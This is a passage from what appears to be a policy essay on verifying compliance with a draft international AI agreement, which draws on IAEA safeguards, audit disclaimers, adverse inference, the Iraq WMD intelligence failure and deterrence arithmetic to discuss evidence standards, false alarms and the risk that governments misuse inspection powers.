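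| Request for clarification | The discrepancy remains after that check | Asks a specific question, with a deadline |
| Special visit | The answer is missing, or an independent record contradicts it | Examines named rooms and files, and questions staff |
| Finding of violation | An expert has identified the prohibited work, or several independent pieces of evidence fit no innocent explanation; the accused has had a chance to reply | Reports the violation and how confident it is |

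In the invented medical-scan case, jobs that used five times the planned computing time would justify questioning the team. If the team replied that the work had overrun, but its logs showed tests on ordinary web pages, inspectors could justify a visit. They could not report a violation until an expert had read the new training rule and the team had tried to explain it. Brundage and colleagues would let an audited company correct factual errors at this stage, but not influence the conclusions.

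Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, used similar grades for Iraq's missiles, which the United Nations limited to a range of 150 kilometres. Experts agreed unanimously, from Iraq's own data, that the Al Samoud 2 could fly farther, so he reported that it was prohibited. They needed Iraq to clarify its data on the Al Fatah before they could judge that missile. A new test stand could take more powerful engines, but nobody had linked it to prohibited work, and Blix made no accusation. AI inspectors would find such judgments harder because Article VIII of the draft agreement sets no limit as clear as 150 kilometres.

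The people who gather the evidence should not also decide the political response. IAEA inspectors report what they found, and a board of member countries decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. According to Nonpro Archive (2025), the board asked for a full assessment of Iran in November 2024 and voted only after receiving it the following year. If the draft AI agreement's council made findings by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself, so the technical body would need the right to issue its own assessment. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access.

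### What a clean result covers

The IAEA can conclude either that the nuclear material a state declared has stayed in peaceful use or, in its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state has. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) explains that inspectors can draw the broader conclusion only if they find no sign of diversion, misuse of declared facilities, or undeclared material and activities.

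The IAEA hasn't drawn the broader conclusion for most states. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of those 137 and only the narrower one for 61. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the same total of 75 for 2025, with evaluations still under way for 63 others.

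Inspectors can be unable to draw the broader conclusion about a state that has done nothing wrong. In 2025 they could not verify some of Ukraine's declared material because of conditions outside Ukraine's control, but they found nothing that raised a proliferation concern. They could not draw even the narrower conclusion for material at several Iranian facilities.

An AI inspectorate could make the same distinction. It might report that a country's declared chips and projects appeared to comply, and report separately on undeclared ones. The second statement should specify what inspectors could have found. For example, if they had a 90 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, they could reasonably report "no sign" of one. That would not justify a claim of "no prohibited research", because Scher considers clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable.

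Either statement could soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse automatically when any assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding about a company's declared chips might lapse when the company opens a new data centre.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an inspectorate monitors 50,000 research projects, of which 20 break the rules. An automated screen catches 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

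- violators flagged: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- honest projects flagged: 49,980 × 0.01 ≈ 500

Of the 518 flagged projects, only 18, or 3.5 per cent, are real violations. A flag therefore justifies a question and very little else.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to the number of violators. With no violators, the screen would still flag about 500 projects, and chance would commonly move that figure by 20 or so in either direction. An inspectorate that received 518 flags could not tell whether there were 20 violators or none.

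A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table assumes every check has the same error rates.

| Rule for pursuing a project | Violators caught | Honest projects pursued | Share that are real violations | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 18 | 500 | 3.5% | 2 |
| Both of two checks flag it | 16 | 5 | 76% | 4 |
| All three of three checks flag it | 15 | Almost none | Over 99% | 5 |
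| Either of two checks flags it | 20 | 995 | 2% | Almost none |

Requiring two flags cuts the number of honest projects under suspicion from 500 to 5 but raises the number of missed violators from about two to about four. The second flag may well be worth requiring before a special visit, which is expensive and exposes secrets, but perhaps not before a short written question.

The second check has to use a different method from the first. If the first is an AI model reading logs, a similar model reading the same logs will repeat many of its mistakes. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the 500 honest projects, only 6 per cent of the projects pursued would be real violations. It would be better to have an expert read the code. At one day per project, the 518 reviews would take one person about two and a half years, so a small team could manage them.

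Honest researchers also go through the screen repeatedly. A project with a 1 per cent chance of a false flag each year has almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one over ten years. Under a two-check rule, the ten-year chance is about 0.1 per cent. Past flags that were never confirmed shouldn't count against a laboratory, or long-running projects will look suspicious just because they are old.

### When a refusal counts as evidence

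Financial auditors often face clients who withhold information. The PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a standard from the body that oversees audits of American public companies, covers situations where, for example, an auditor cannot watch a stock count or write to customers to confirm what they owe. The auditor has to decide whether the remaining evidence is enough for an opinion. If the client imposed the restriction and it significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion, which is called a "disclaimer".

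A disclaimer differs from an adverse opinion, in which the auditor concludes that the accounts are wrong. But it still harms the company, because lenders and regulators want accounts that an auditor has vouched for. The company therefore gains little by blocking the audit, and the auditor doesn't have to guess what it is hiding. International auditing standards also list denied access as a possible sign of fraud, which is a reason to investigate further.

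Courts sometimes go further and draw an *adverse inference*: they assume the missing evidence would have harmed the party that withheld it. Since 2015, American federal judges may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. Under that rule, a laboratory would be fairly safe if it routinely deleted logs after 90 days, but would risk an adverse inference if it deleted them an hour after receiving notice of an inspection.

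An AI inspectorate could fairly draw an adverse inference if:

- the agreement required the laboratory to keep the record and show it to inspectors;
- inspectors asked for that specific record, and the laboratory withheld it or deliberately destroyed it;
- the laboratory also refused a way to protect its secrets, such as review by a neutral expert;
- it gave no other reason that inspectors could confirm, such as a fire;
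- the inference covers only what the record would have shown.

The offer of a neutral expert matters because honest laboratories have secrets too. Suppose 80 per cent of violators would refuse to show inspectors their code, but so would 40 per cent of honest laboratories. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of only 2, raising the probability of a violation in a project flagged once from 3.5 to about 7 per cent. If a neutral expert offered to read the code instead, perhaps 60 per cent of violators and 4 per cent of honest laboratories would still refuse. That refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 15, raising the probability to about 35 per cent. These percentages are invented for illustration. Even a 35 per cent probability is too low for a finding of prohibited research.

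The agreement could also make refusal a violation in itself, which is how the IAEA's board has dealt with Iran. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA (2026). Iran had a serious security concern, since Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. But by June inspectors had been unable to check its declared enriched uranium for nearly a year.

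The IAEA board passed the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. It restates that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material and sites constitute non-compliance. On diversion, it keeps to the evidence, stating that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons but not finding that any has.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

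In October 2002, despite missing evidence, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to President George W. Bush, concluded that all of these judgments were wrong.

The commission criticised analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq turn into a presumption that it had weapons. Analysts began to demand evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons, and some took contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programmes and failed to account for old stocks.

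Most agencies thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called that a cover story, so hardly any answer could have counted in Iraq's favour.

Gaps in Iraq's accounts had a similar effect. On 28 January 2003, Bush said of Saddam Hussein's suspected anthrax, "He's given no evidence that he has destroyed it" (The White House, 2003). Two weeks later, Blix told the Security Council that an Iraqi document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against concluding that the agent existed but did not rule it out. By then, his inspectors had made more than 400 unannounced visits, almost always with prompt access, and had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He repeated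 the warning after the invasion, as UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reported.

In *Regime Strategic Intent*, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, offers an explanation for the country's behaviour. Iraq's weapons capability had been essentially gone since 1991. Saddam wanted to end sanctions, but also to preserve his scientists' expertise and minimise foreign intrusion and loss of face. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret, so it could not easily prove that they were gone. In 1995 it admitted hiding missiles and parts, and said it had destroyed them by late 1991. The United Nations could not verify this and became more suspicious. The survey group later found no evidence that Iraq had kept any of the missiles.

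Iraq had a duty to account for its weapons. Blix insisted that Iraq had to produce the evidence, and inspectors could fairly report that it had not. The analysts' mistake was to infer that Iraq probably had the agent because it had not shown that the agent was destroyed. An auditor who disclaims an opinion doesn't make that inference, and a company can have the disclaimer removed by opening its books.

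Gaps can still be useful evidence. Inspectors doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration for similar reasons, and new searches in 2026 found undeclared weapons. To avoid the mistake over Iraq, an AI inspectorate could write down before each visit which results would *lower* its suspicion. If it can't think of any, it probably won't learn much from the visit. It should also check how many separate sources it has, because the commission found that daily reports to the president seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source.

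The Iraqi problem could easily recur with AI, since deleted files leave nothing to measure. A company that wants credit for destroying a prohibited model should do it in front of inspectors and keep a list of the people involved. In February 2003, only five weeks before the invasion, Iraq gave Blix the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, so that inspectors could interview them.

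### Research on the boundary of the rules

Sometimes inspectors will know exactly what a team did and still disagree about whether the rules allowed it. Under the draft agreement, the Research Controls division would decide. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations and researchers register their plans with the inspectorate before starting work, so that it can warn them if a plan is likely to break the rules. Automated screening could keep these reviews quick.

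Pre-registration mainly prevents honest mistakes, but it also makes deliberate violations easier to recognise. If 100 teams a year violated the restrictions by accident and 20 did so on purpose, only one violation in six would be deliberate. If registration prevented 80 of the accidents, half of the remaining violations would be deliberate. A team that ran a prohibited experiment would also have fewer excuses, because either the inspectorate had wrongly approved its plan or the team had avoided the register, which Scher would treat as a flagrant violation itself.

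Reviewers would still have to guess where each project might lead. Research also changes direction, so unless teams can easily amend their plans, honest teams will soon be in breach. Reviews of medical trials and experiments on people are precedents for checking plans in advance, but they are far slower than AI researchers would tolerate.

Scher's paper doesn't include an appeal route for researchers. One could work as follows:

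1. The division gives written reasons for a refusal within, say, ten working days.
2. The researcher can correct factual errors and propose a narrower experiment.
3. A panel of outside experts, none of them from a competing laboratory, reviews the plan in confidence.
4. A judge can overturn the decision if the division exceeded its powers or ignored its own procedure.

The experiment would have to wait during the appeal, since a discovery is hard to take back. Delay would therefore favour the division, so the panel would need a deadline too. An approval should also bind the inspectorate. US tax rulings are a precedent. The tax authority will rule on a planned transaction in advance, and it generally has to honour the ruling if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. If the division later moved the boundary, it could order approved work to stop, but it should not punish people for work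 they had already done under the approval.

### How governments could misuse these powers

Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also stifle lawful work by applying the rules badly. The measures he lists include monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure workplaces that ban personal devices. A government that wanted to silence a scientist who criticized it could call her project borderline and then read everything she wrote at work. Whistleblower channels carry much less risk because they collect only what people choose to report.

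Besides automated reviewers that report only findings about compliance, he suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

The judge would be a useful protection as long as the host cannot dismiss one who refuses a request. Having a researcher's own government oversee interviews does not help if that government is the threat. An automated reviewer can search for anything its instructions include, so someone independent should check that nobody has added a search for political opinions. The inspectorate could also ban other uses of its files and publish how many people it questions and how many cases it drops. Otherwise, a few cases of harassment would be easy to hide among the about 500 false flags in each round of screening.

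### Daley's feedback argument

Safeguards that limit what inspectors see also leave more doubt about compliance, which can set off Daley's vicious circle of doubt and fear of spying. Suppose the United States asks for minute-by-minute power readings from Chinese data centres to check for undeclared training. China worries that the readings will reveal how often its equipment fails, and offers daily totals instead. Critics in Washington object that daily totals could conceal a training run, and demand the original readings plus access to the buildings, which gives China more reason to suspect that the purpose was spying all along.

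A government deciding what to share will also assume the worst about what its rival could work out from stored data with future AI systems. Domestic opponents of an agreement can also keep raising the standard of proof, as they did over the 1963 test ban. Daley expects some of their technical objections to reveal real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement.

He proposes remedies to slow the cycle. He would separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and have experts attack the monitoring system under scenarios agreed in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both sides trusted could publish the results without the methods. A government that wanted more access would then have to point to a weakness shown by testing. He also wants joint technical trials before negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban,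 but it took two decades, which is much too slow for AI.

Baker draws a more hopeful answer from nuclear arms control. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker concludes that governments could manage the secrecy problem for AI too, if they first developed privacy-preserving ways to check chips and started with a limited system. His argument covers large-scale training on specialised chips. It is less reassuring for research, where the inspector may have to judge the secret itself.

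Others would lower the standard of proof. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that cheating only has to be detectable and costly enough to make compliance the rational choice. Wagman formerly headed Israel's authority on money laundering and terrorist financing. If *p* is the chance of detection, *G* the gain from cheating undetected and *L* the loss if caught, cheating doesn't pay when:

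p × L > (1 − p) × G

With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be more than four times the gain. Fines, prison sentences and the loss of a licence could meet that condition for most companies. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage over its rivals is much harder to deter, because no penalty may seem large enough. Daley argues that a country has little reason to join and accept monitoring at all if it thinks it is winning the race to superintelligence.
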